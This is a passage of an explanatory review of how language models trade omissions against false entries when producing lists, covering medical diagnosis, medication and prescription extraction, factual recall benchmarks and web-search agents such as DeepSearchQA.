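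The doctors were replying to patients, and Li and colleagues point out that doctors tend to give a few leading possibilities, so their low recall doesn't show that they overlooked dangerous conditions. The comparison favors the models, because other models wrote the reference sets and may also tend to list many conditions.

The researchers then had a model rewrite each question as a neutral case description in the third person. Precision rose in all five models, and recall fell. GPT-5-mini's recall of safety-critical diagnoses dropped from 44.3% to 25.3%, and its lists shrank from 7.5 diagnoses to 3.4. Li and colleagues attribute such changes to the removal of emotional language, irrelevant details and other features of patients' writing. But the rewriting instructions also required every question to end by asking for the single most likely diagnosis. A model asked for one diagnosis can be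 expected to list fewer, so the drop in recall may come largely from the new question.

Telling the models to include dangerous possibilities raised their recall of safety-critical diagnoses but made the lists much longer. GPT-4.1-mini's average rose from 3.8 diagnoses to 8.4 on the rewritten questions. Li and colleagues judged the longer lists much less useful, but a list of eight may still be acceptable to a doctor who wants to be sure of considering every dangerous cause.

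True recall of safety-critical diagnoses may be lower than these figures because the reference sets are incomplete. When clinicians reviewed 50 questions, at least one clinician added a safety-critical diagnosis for 56% of them. The scoring probably also missed some correct answers, which would make the figures too low. When the judges rejected a pair of diagnoses, clinicians often considered the two a close or vague match. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

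### Advice rated for both errors

In two other studies, specialists rated false content and completeness separately. They rated advice, not lists, so the figures are shares of answers and can't be compared with precision and recall. The studies do show that the two ratings can differ sharply for the same answers.

*AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (Zhai, Bar and colleagues, 2025) gave five systems 50 questions about multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Three specialists assessed every answer without knowing which system had written it. They judged whether it contained fabricated information, which the study calls hallucination, and rated its accuracy and comprehensiveness on four-point scales. The table shows the average share of answers that received each rating.

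| System | Hallucination | Fully comprehensive | Completely accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 3.3% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| HopeAI | 5.3% | 32.7% | 31.3% |
| Myelo | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.0% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |

OpenAI's o1-preview had the lowest hallucination rate, but the specialists considered only 8.0% of its answers fully comprehensive. In three of the scenarios, for example, all five systems frequently left out talquetamab, a newly approved drug that would have been suitable.

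The low hallucination rates also exclude many false recommendations. Four of the systems, including o1-preview, recommended belantamab mafodotin, which the manufacturer had withdrawn from the market. Because the drug exists, recommending it is a misplaced entry rather than a fabricated one. The separate accuracy ratings, which were much worse than the hallucination rates, reflect such errors better.

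These models are long out of date, and the study has other problems. Zhai and colleagues write in one place that the general-purpose models answered only from what they had learned, and in another that some of them could search the web. They also date all the answers to June 2024, although o1-preview came out that September. HopeAI, which gave by far the most comprehensive answers, is made by a company that employs at least one of the researchers. The contrast between few fabrications and many incomplete answers doesn't depend on HopeAI, since it is stronger in the other four systems.

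Newer systems did much better on an easier subject. In July 2026, *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 15 questions about rectal prolapse, in which the rectum slips out of place. The questions came from common Google searches, such as what causes the condition and which operations can repair it.

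For each question, the researchers made a checklist of key points from clinical guidelines. Two specialists, who didn't know which system had written each answer, found no substantive factual errors in the 75 answers and rated 69 of them fully accurate. The median answer covered 91.7% of the points on its checklist.

The specialists also looked for critical omissions, meaning missing information that could affect a diagnosis, a treatment decision or how soon a patient seeks care. Ten of the 15 questions had such information on their checklists, which gave 50 answers to assess. Six of these answers (12%) had a critical omission, five from DeepSeek and one from Gemini.

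DeepSeek's rate of 5 in 10 suggests a real weakness, but no difference between any two systems was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Each system also answered each question only once. The checklists cover what is important for patients according to guidelines, so an answer could score 100% and still leave out a rare complication that a complete list would include.

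Zhang and colleagues used the free versions of the services with default settings, and Perplexity was in search mode. Some answers may therefore have come from web pages, which makes the good results weaker evidence of what the models know without a search.

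## Medical lists extracted from patient records

When a user supplies a patient's record and asks for every medicine, diagnosis or allergy in it, the model doesn't have to recall the items from its training. An omission can be a reading error, if the model failed to detect the item, or a selection error, if it detected the item but excluded it as not belonging on the list. If software first searches a long record and passes on only some passages, an item may also be missing because it never reached the model.

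The article *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* points out that a reader can check a suspicious entry by following a link to the source note, but can fully check for omissions only by reading the whole record. *RxEval* (2026), a test of medication recommendations, describes cases in which two strong models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, overlooked information stated in the record, such as an allergy or a current medicine.

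### Active medicines in 200 synthetic records

In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Sanjoy Pator tested whether models can list every medicine a patient currently takes. A simulator generated 200 patients aged 40 to 75, with 1 to 16 active medicines each and a median of 5. The records also included medicines the patients had stopped taking, and each refill was a separate entry. In the prompt, Pator defined an active medicine as one with the status "active" and asked for names exactly as they appear in the data.

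Each model read every patient's medication history in four formats:

- **Raw JSON:** nested data of the kind that hospital systems exchange, limited to 100 entries but with every active medicine kept.
- **Table:** one row per entry in date order, with a column for status.
- **Narrative:** one sentence per medicine, with the active ones first under their own heading.
- **Timeline:** one line per entry in date order, with the status inside the line.

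The table gives mean precision, then mean recall.

| Model | Raw JSON | Table | Narrative | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.81 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.87 |

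Mean precision was higher than mean recall in 15 of the 20 combinations and equal to it in the other five. Four of those ties come from BioMistral, a medical model not trained to follow instructions. The scoring program could read almost none of its answers and gave them 0 on both measures, so these ties carry no information about omissions.

Unreadable answers also distort Phi's scores. With raw JSON, the program couldn't read 33 of Phi's 200 answers. Without those, Phi's mean precision was about 0.87 and its mean recall 0.71. Pator reports that roughly 27% of the model's entries were false, but more than half of that shortfall in precision comes from the unreadable answers.

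Mistral's recall rose from 0.67 with raw JSON to 0.90 with the narrative. The narrative had already separated active medicines from past ones, so the model mainly had to copy the names under a heading. A program could produce the whole list without a model by selecting entries with the status "active", which is how Pator made the reference list. Real records are harder because they have missing fields, inconsistent formatting and transcription errors.

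Llama-3.3-70B gave a fully correct list for 196 of the 200 patients with raw JSON but only 174 with the timeline. The paper attributes the drop to difficulty sorting events by time, but also reports that most of the model's 73 false entries in the timeline format were correct medicines with a catalog code added after the name. Exact matching counted each of these as both an omission and a false entry, so the added codes explain much of the apparent drop.

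The study tested only open models, all from 2024 or earlier, and none of the strongest systems available when it appeared.

### Patients with many medicines

In the smaller models, recall fell as the number of active medicines rose. Pator puts these models' limit at about 7 to 10 medicines. Mistral's recall was 0.96 for patients with one medicine and 0.24 for those with 11, so it listed fewer than three of the 11 on average. Few patients are likely to have had 11 medicines, so the 0.24 figure is uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B's recall fell less, to about 0.80 for patients with ten or more medicines, and Llama-3.3-70B's stayed nearly perfect for patients with up to 16.

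Recall was about the same for patients with 10 years of medication history as for those with more than 25, so the paper concludes that the small models had trouble writing out long lists rather than reading long records. An average over all patients mostly reflects short lists, so a tester should also report recall by list length.

The missing medicines were often common ones. With raw JSON, Mistral left out hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug, for 34 of the 53 patients taking it. By contrast, models that list side effects from memory tend to miss the rare ones. Medicines with long names were also more likely to be missing. With the narrative, 37% of Mistral's omissions had names of more than 50 characters, compared with 22% of its correct entries. Mistral may have listed some of these under shortened names that failed the exact match.

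### Medicines, histories and allergies in real records

A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did well on real hospital documents. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) converted about 300,000 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital into tables, using this small, cheap model to extract the medication lists and medical histories. Simple rules handled 99.1% of the allergy lists, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the rest. Three doctors then compared a sample of 171 model-extracted lists of each kind with the original text.

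| List | Precision | Recall | Fully correct lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines on admission | 99.7% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| Medicines at discharge | 98.6% | 98.6% | 84.8% |
| Past medical history | 97.5% | 97.5% | 72.8% |
| Allergies | 99.8% | 100.0% | 98.5% |

More than a quarter of the medical histories had at least one error, even though about 97 in 100 items were right.

The doctors marked 231 omissions and 14 fabrications in 13,744 judgments across all ten kinds of content they reviewed. They defined a fabrication as an extracted item that the source text doesn't support. One omission was sliding-scale insulin, the eighteenth item on a patient's medication list. In one fabrication, the model recorded two stents as coronary stents, although the note didn't include their location.

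For medical histories, there were 66 omissions and only 3 fabrications, yet precision and recall were equal. Other errors, including 26 items with a changed meaning and 46 with a wrong detail such as the category, appear to count as false entries in the published precision. The counts of omissions and fabrications alone understate how often an entry needs correcting.

Two choices make the medication scores look better than they might in a hospital. The calculation excludes items that the doctors considered ambiguous, which were 24% of the judgments for discharge medicines and 19% for medicines on admission. Most of these disputes were about missing strengths or doses rather than whether the drug was on the list. The software had also split each summary into sections beforehand, so the model was given the medication section and never had to find a drug mentioned only in the account of the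 hospital stay.

### Diagnoses and summaries in Synthetic Hospital

The balance of errors differed when models had to work out diagnoses. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) built records for 1,268 fictional patients from medical exam questions and tested ten models on 200 of them. In one task, the model read a patient's notes from several visits and listed the diagnoses. In another, it summarized the record, and the scorer checked the summary for up to 20 key findings, such as fever or abdominal pain.

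The table shows six of the ten models. The hallucination rate here refers to clinical findings that the record doesn't support.

| Model | Diagnosis precision | Diagnosis recall | Findings omitted from summary | Summary hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5 | 68.7% | 78.7% | 46.8% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 60.6% | 78.7% | 49.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 64.5% | 78.1% | 51.1% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 73.8% | 45.0% | 0.1% |
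| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.3% | 68.2% | 60.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 66.8% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 0.3% |

Eight of the ten models had higher recall than precision for diagnoses. The reference lists have 3.6 diagnoses on average, so Claude Opus 4.6's scores correspond to a list of about five, of which more than two are wrong. DeepSeek's list would have slightly fewer correct diagnoses and about one wrong diagnosis. Park and colleagues write that the models with high recall achieve it by listing too many diagnoses. That fits Claude Opus 4.6 but not Kimi, which had the highest precision and tied for the highest recall.

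This task is only partly extraction. The researchers hid the doctor's assessment and plan in each note. Later notes list the diagnoses from earlier visits, but the model usually had to infer the most recent diagnosis from symptoms and test results. A wrong diagnosis can therefore come from faulty reasoning about findings that the model read correctly. The scoring also ignored diagnoses that were in the record but not on the reference list, so these can't explain the low precision.

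The summaries had a fabrication rate of at most 0.9% for any model, but they omitted 45% to 62% of the key findings. Much of this omission was selection, because the prompt asked for the patient's current problems and the course of the illness, not for every finding. Seven doctors who did the same task for 13 patients had an average F1 of only 0.05, while the models' averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.55. The doctors evidently left out most of the findings on the reference list, so the omission rate is a poor measure of how much the models failed to read.

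How a model gets the record also affects the two tasks differently. When GPT-5.3 searched the records of 100 patients with tools instead of receiving the relevant parts in one prompt, its severity-weighted F1 for diagnoses rose from 0.71 to 0.84, but its F1 for summaries fell from 0.34 to 0.14.

### Why the studies point in different directions

In the medication study, models had to copy items that the record labels as active, while the diagnosis task rewarded guesses about what the findings meant. Another study shows how the task affected two models from the medication study. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 older models on 29 conditions in 380 real notes, with a separate yes-or-no question for each condition. The models had no list to write, so they couldn't stop early. Llama-3.1-8B had 76% recall and 54% precision,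 and Llama-3.3-70B had 76% and 70%. In the medication study, neither model's recall exceeded its precision in any format.

The choice of model also matters. On the same notes and questions, GPT-4o had a recall of 64% and a precision of 79%, whereas the two Llama models had higher recall than precision.

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions, because a model can have low precision while making up almost nothing. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, asked GPT-5.2 which of 17 kinds of neurological problem appeared in each of 100 notes. Its recall was 92% and its precision 73%. The researchers reviewed the apparent false entries and found no clear hallucinations. Some entries seemed to be valid items missing from the reference set. Others treated a past symptom as current or inferred a symptom from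 a medicine.

The balance between omissions and wrong answers can even change within one patient's care. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 people with cancer of the upper throat. Wrong decisions were the main failure in staging, which describes how far a tumor has spread (48.2%). Omissions were more common in the initial work-up (33.4%) and in follow-up (30.4%). The study tested clinical decisions rather than list extraction, but its results are another reason to measure both errors for each task instead of assuming that omissions are the main problem.

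### Handwritten prescriptions and the number of attempted fields

In RxScribe Bench, which uses handwritten prescriptions from India, Somil and colleagues sort fabrications into three tiers by severity. The medication tier covers invented drugs and wrong active ingredients. The clinical tier covers unsupported diagnoses, symptoms, tests and similar details, and the administrative tier covers items such as the prescriber's registration. The first four columns of figures are totals over 600 runs per model.

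| Model | Medication | Clinical | Administrative | All fabrications | Blank fields filled in | Clear fields skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 790 | 381 | 1,771 | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 833 | 474 | 1,837 | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 595 | 325 | 1,366 | 8.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 892 | 770 | 2,211 | 20.7% | 10.5% |

Gemini had fewer medication fabrications than GPT-5.6 but more fabrications in total, which Somil and colleagues attribute to Gemini filling in more fields. The last two columns show that the extra entries were mostly in fields that were blank on the prescription. Both models skipped about the same share of clearly written fields, but Gemini wrote something in 17.1% of the blank ones, more than twice GPT-5.6's share.

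Muse Spark had the fewest fabrications in every tier, but it also skipped more clear fields than any other model. A model that returned an empty form would have no fabrications. Testers therefore need to report how many fields the model attempted, separately for fields with content and fields without it.

The medication tier also tests both reading and knowledge, because most of its errors are wrong active ingredients, which the model usually has to supply from memory. Someone who wants to measure reading alone should score the active-ingredient column separately.

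A very small model can list few false medicines and still miss most of the real ones. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tested models that run on a phone. Given only the lines with signs of a prescription and the lines next to them, Gemma 3 270M had 94% precision but found only 20% of the medicines. The larger Qwen3-0.6B found 90% of the medicines on typed sheets but none of the 45 on handwritten ones.

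## Lists of facts recalled without a search tool

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology added list questions to TREC, its long-running evaluation of search systems, in 2001. QAMPARI and RoMQA, two question sets from 2023, also require many answers per question and measure how much a system's answers overlap with the correct ones. Newer tests measure how many items a model can name from memory alone. On general knowledge, even leading models have often left out most of the valid items and filled the list with false ones.

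### ListQA

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran published ListQA in October 2026. Its 9,045 questions come from 3,765 Wikipedia tables, mostly about sports, entertainment, politics and films. About three fifths ask for a flat list, such as the Academy Awards that the film *All Quiet on the Western Front* won. The others ask for a nested list, in which each entry has several details. One of these asks for the large stadiums and arenas that opened in California from 2017 to 2024, with the year, city, capacity, type and home teams of each. The judge rejects an entry if a requested detail is missing or wrong.

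The test covered 34 models, 31 of them without extended reasoning. Among those 31, GPT-5.4 had the highest average F1, 36.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 35.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 44.5% on flat lists and 24.9% on nested ones, and every other model also did worse on nested lists.

Some models also answered using extended reasoning or the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. The table gives the average F1 of three models that did both.

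| Model | Memory alone | With extended reasoning | With the source page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 37.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0% | 36.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0% | 18.7% | 80.5% |

Extended reasoning raised the scores of all eight models tested with and without it, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 3.3 points, but its reasoning budget was 2,048 tokens. Giving models the source page raised scores far more. With the page, Gemma 4 31B overtook GPT-5.4 mini. The gain from the page doesn't show whether a model never learned the missing facts or learned them but couldn't recall them, because the page supplies the facts in either case.

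Two models that always reason, Gemini 3.1 Pro (60.7%) and Gemini 3 Flash (56.4%), scored much higher than the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at a low reasoning setting and wrote the fewest tokens of the four models whose reasoning the researchers could count separately, so its lead probably comes from better recall, not longer reasoning. These two results date from April 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since, so the best current systems may score higher.

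### Omissions and false entries in ListQA

The headline F1 score combines the two errors, but the paper's appendices report them separately in two ways. In the first, a program searches the whole answer for the exact text of each reference item, and searches the reference list for each of the model's entries. For nested lists, it checks each detail separately, so a half-correct entry gets partial credit.

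| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, extended reasoning | 59.6% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning | 43.2% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.2% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 43.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 43.7% |

Extended reasoning raised precision more than recall in both models that ran with and without it. The models seem to have used it more to remove wrong entries than to find missing ones.

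The second set of figures comes from people who graded a sample of answers. GPT-5.4 had 35% precision and 37% recall, and Claude Opus 4.7 had about 38% for both. These figures are better evidence than those from exact text matching, but they cover only about 200 questions per model.

Neither method shows omissions far outnumbering false entries. The prompt's instruction to give 3 to 10 entries may explain this. In the graded sample, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 5.4 entries per answer and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 5.0, while the reference lists in the full test average 4.7 items. When an answer is about as long as the reference list, precision and recall have to be similar, because each divides the same number of valid entries by a similar total. Without the instruction, the models might have written shorter lists with fewer false entries, or longer lists with more.

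Some answers were too short despite the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 listed only one or two items in 12.1% of its answers. These answers must all be incomplete, because every reference list has at least three items. Extended reasoning had no consistent effect on the share of such answers, which rose from 14.0% to 21.7% for GPT-5.4 mini and fell from 20.2% to 0.7% for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B.

All the models did better on facts that never change than on questions about a specific period. They did best on content about the Americas and worst on Africa and Asia. About 78% of the questions concern the United States, so the average is a poor measure of performance on other regions. About 15% of the questions require the items in a particular order, such as the first four winners of a prize. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 on these questions fell from 55.5% when any order was acceptable to 43.1% when each item had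 to be in the right position.

ListQA's longest reference list has 8 items, so it doesn't test long lists. The scoring gives no credit for admitting ignorance, and it counts valid items as wrong if they aren't on the reference list.

### KnowledgeBerg

KnowledgeBerg (April 2026) has longer lists, with a median of 12 items and a maximum of 161. Zhang and colleagues drew on expert sources such as the Gene Ontology, which catalogs the functions of genes, and the NCBI Taxonomy, which classifies living things.

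When 11 open models were asked to write the lists, F1 ranged from 5.3% to 36.9%. The main results don't include precision and recall, so they don't show whether the models more often left items out or made them up.

The researchers also wrote 4,800 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning over the same lists. For example, a model might have to select the constellations of a certain kind and count them. Each question has 8 to 10 options, so random guessing would be right 10% to 12.5% of the time.

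| Model | F1 on listing | Accuracy on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.9% | 35.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 33.3% | 19.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Phi-4-14B | 25.2% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12.2% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 5.3% | 24.4% |

Qwen3.5-27B had the highest accuracy on multiple choice but was poor at listing, while Mistral-Small-24B was good at listing but had low accuracy on multiple choice. Part of Mistral's low accuracy may come from formatting, because the scoring counts unreadable answers as wrong. Across individual questions, the rank correlation between multiple-choice and listing scores was 0.002, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

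A complete list can help with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the full list, asked them to reason step by step, or did both.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 31.9% |
| Model writes its own list first | 33.3% |
| Full list supplied | 33.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34.1% |
| Full list and step-by-step reasoning | 46.8% |

Giving the models the full list raised their scores by 2.0 points when they answered directly and by 12.7 points when they reasoned step by step. The near-zero correlation may therefore arise because models that answer directly make little use of a list, even a complete one. Gaps in knowledge still caused many errors in Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model that answered 65% of the questions correctly with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers attributed 42 of 100 sampled errors to missing knowledge and 38 to mistakes in applying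 it.

To measure how much of a set a model can name, a tester has to ask for the list rather than rely on the model's accuracy on questions about the set.

### Answers with no items, one item or many

A knowledge base stores facts in a fixed form, such as a country and the countries it borders. Since 2022, an annual challenge has asked teams to fill in such facts from a language model's memory. The right answer may have no items, one or many. Mauritius, for example, has no land neighbors, and the Dominican Republic has one. *Prompting as Probing*, which describes a 2022 entry, shows that the first challenge included both empty answers and answers with several items.

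The 2025 edition of LM-KBC had six kinds of question, and all five teams had to use Qwen3-8B, a small open model. *LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning entry, which generated several answers to each question and combined them, had an average F1 of 0.44.

In 2026, the challenge moved to a workshop on automated knowledge base construction. The rules allow any open models with up to 32 billion parameters in total but still forbid search and further training (AKBC, 2026). *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) describes an entry that used Mistral-Small-24B and had an average F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.30 for the organizers' baseline.

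The table gives the results of the 2025 winner and the F1 of REAP.

| Question | Valid items | Precision, 2025 | Recall, 2025 | F1, 2025 | F1, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that share a land border | None, one or several | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| City where a person died | None or one | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Stock exchanges that list a company | None, one or several | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
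| Area of a place | One number | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Capacity of a venue | One number | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Winners of an award | Many | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The rise from 0.44 to 0.62 reflects more than progress in method, because REAP used a model three times as large and the organizers had cleaned the data and added alternative names. Both averages weight every question equally, and only 10 of the more than 470 test questions in each year ask for award winners, so a system can score well overall while failing on long lists.

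Blank answers distort the precision figures. One 2025 entry had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0 on award winners, apparently because it left seven of the ten answers blank and the scoring counted each blank as fully precise.

The scoring also appears to give full recall whenever the reference list is empty, whatever the model writes. This would explain why the 2025 baseline had a recall of 0.65 but an F1 of only 0.08 when asked for people's cities of death. If the rule works this way, at least 57 of the 100 people had an empty reference list, most likely because they were still alive or the city was unknown. A program that always returned an empty list would then have had an F1 of at least 0.57, higher than any of the five entries. Testers should therefore score questions with an empty reference list separately and report how often the model correctly answers "none".

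### Using an explicit empty answer

REAP prompts the model to check whether an answer exists before giving one. For a company, the model first considers whether the company is private or a subsidiary without its own listing, and if so, returns an empty list. When Bui and colleagues removed this step, average F1 on the validation questions, a separate set for use during development, fell from 0.65 to 0.57. F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.57 on stock exchanges and from 0.50 to 0.36 on cities of death, because the model invented answers for questions that had none.

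With this step, REAP returns the same empty list when a person is alive and when the model can't supply a dead person's place of death, so users can't tell a correct and complete answer from an omission. A tester can avoid this by asking for "none" in the first case and "unknown" in the second.

*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) describes another entry from that year, which samples 64 to 256 answers to each question and keeps the items that recur. If nothing recurs, it returns an empty list, so here too an empty list can mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

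That entry uses a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, because its developers found that base models can recall facts better than instruction-trained versions. In ListQA, however, the instruction-trained versions of three models scored 3 to 7 points higher than the base versions. The two findings may differ because of how the models were asked. ListQA scored a single answer in a strict format, and the base models often mixed flat and nested entries in the same list.

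### What longer lists do to each error

In ListQA, list length had little effect on scores. Models typically scored 1 to 3 points higher on questions with three items than on longer ones, and their scores were fairly stable from four to eight items. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report only F1 by length, so longer lists may have had more omissions and fewer false entries, or the reverse. In KnowledgeBerg, multiple-choice accuracy was lowest for lists of more than 50 items, but the main results don't break down the listing scores by length.

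In the 2025 challenge, both errors were far more common for awards than for land borders. Some of the award lists are much longer, with hundreds of winners. The Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, has 229 in the training data. Length may not be the only reason for the difference, because many award winners are also more obscure than countries.

Whether omissions or made-up entries were the worse error depended on how Kalo and colleagues used the model. The table applies each system's average precision and recall to an imaginary award with 100 winners. The counts are rough because the team had only 10 awards and blank answers can raise the precision figures.

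| System | Precision | Recall | Winners named | Winners omitted | False names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combines several answers (overall winner) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 19 | 81 | about 340 |
| Splits the question into parts | 0.16 | 0.21 | 21 | 79 | about 105 |
| Changes how the model reasons | 0.16 | 0.04 | 4 | 96 | about 19 |
| Organizers' baseline | 0.24 | 0.09 | 9 | 91 | about 29 |

The system that split the question named about as many award winners as the system that won overall, with less than a third as many false names. REAP also splits award questions, asking once for all the winners, four times for those of particular periods, and once for less prominent or non-Western ones. When Bui and colleagues replaced these with a single question, F1 on awards in the validation set fell from 0.25 to 0.00. They don't publish precision and recall for awards, so it is unclear how many false names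 came with the additional winners.

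## Lists compiled by searching the web and the literature

An agent is a language model that runs searches, opens pages and chooses its next step based on what it finds. When someone asks an agent for every clinical trial of a drug, it has to combine results from several sources and merge the duplicates. If it misses a duplicate, the same trial appears twice, once under its registry title and once under the title of the journal article. The list loses a valid item if the agent merges two different trials with similar titles.

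The agent also has to decide when to stop searching without knowing how many items remain. It can estimate that number from the overlap between independent searches, but not from a single search.

### Where a search loses items

A valid item can drop out of the answer at three stages:

- **Missed source:** the agent never opened a page that names the item.
- **Unreported item:** the agent opened such a page but left the item out.
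- **Unsupported entry:** the agent listed the item with a detail that its pages don't support. If the tester scores whole rows, this counts as both an omission and a false entry.

Suppose a reference list gives the number of participants in each of 50 trials. The agent writes 36 rows, of which 30 are right, so 20 trials lack a correct row. To find out why, the tester looks for each of those 20 in the answer and in the log, which records the agent's searches and the pages it opened.

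| Stage | Items lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Missed source | 12 | 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76 |
| Unreported item | 5 | 33 ÷ 38 = 0.87 |
| Unsupported entry | 3 | 30 ÷ 33 = 0.91 |

The three shares multiply to 0.60, which is the agent's recall. If the agent had opened a page for every trial and kept the same shares at the later stages, recall would have been 0.79, so better searching alone would not make the list complete.

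Precision is 30 ÷ 36, or 0.83. Three of the six false rows are trials with an unsupported number of participants. The other three match nothing on the reference list, so the tester has to check whether each one is fabricated, misplaced or a valid item missing from the reference list.

### DeepSearchQA

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Google, published DeepSearchQA in January 2026. It has 900 questions in 17 fields, including politics, finance, science, health and history. One question asks for every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Each question names a date or a fixed source, so its answer should not change.

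Some questions have a single answer, while others require a set, either every item that meets a condition or the answers to several sub-questions. Each question's writer supplied its answer, and three reviewers then researched the question without seeing that answer. The team compared the results, resolved the differences and removed ambiguous questions. The reviewers did their own searches, so unlike ListQA's auditors, they could find items that the writer had missed.

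A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each entry with the reference list. The scoring then puts each answer in one of four categories:

- **Fully correct:** every valid item and nothing else.
- **Partly correct:** some of the valid items but not all, with or without false entries.
- **Complete with extra entries:** every valid item and at least one false entry, such as a list of the planets that includes Pluto.
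- **Fully incorrect:** no valid items.

The table gives the share of answers in each category for seven of the ten systems. The partly correct share is 100% minus the three published shares.

| System | Fully correct | Partly correct | Complete with extras | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0% |
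| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 19.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6% | 20.8% | 9.9% | 12.8% | 76.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 20.1% | 66.5% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 40.4% | 27.7% | 7.8% | 24.2% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 21.2% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 40.2% |

Every system gave partly correct answers more often than complete answers with extra entries. This doesn't prove that omissions outnumbered false entries, because a partly correct answer can contain both. Average precision and recall would show which error was more common, but the published results give only F1, which combines them.

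The two leading systems' shares of fully correct answers were too close to show which system was better, since each share has a margin of error of about 3 points. Google made the test, the judge and the first-place system.

For Gemini Deep Research, F1 was about 16 points higher than the share of fully correct answers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this gap to agents that miss the most obscure items and agents that add entries after the list is complete. The fully correct share rose from 67.2% with one attempt to 85.7% with eight. If the 85.7% figure counts a question as solved when any of the eight attempts was right, a user would still need to know which attempt to trust.

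The published failures include errors at different stages of the search:

- Gemini Deep Research found all the EU countries that met the conditions in a question about freight. It could not find exact tonnages, so it estimated them and ranked the countries wrongly.
- GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet with the punctuality records of US airports, could not open it and stopped. Gemini Deep Research came across the same data, went on to other sources and got part of the answer.
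- GPT-5 Pro listed the botanists whose papers are in a library's collection but did not remove those who had held a certain professorship.

The researchers class the last case as a failure to stop, but the agent had already found the right names and failed to apply the condition, so more searching would not have helped. They also acknowledge that they score only the final list, so they can't distinguish a careful search from a lucky guess.

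### Later scores depend on the search setup

Claude Opus 4.5 had an F1 of 40.2% in the January results. In March 2026, Wizwand's *Deep Search Question Answering on Deep SearchQA* (2026), a page that collects published scores, listed the same model with a score of 80. The page's figure for Gemini 3 Pro matches that model's January F1, so the scores are probably comparable. The most likely reason for the difference is how Claude searched, such as which tools it had and how many steps it could take.

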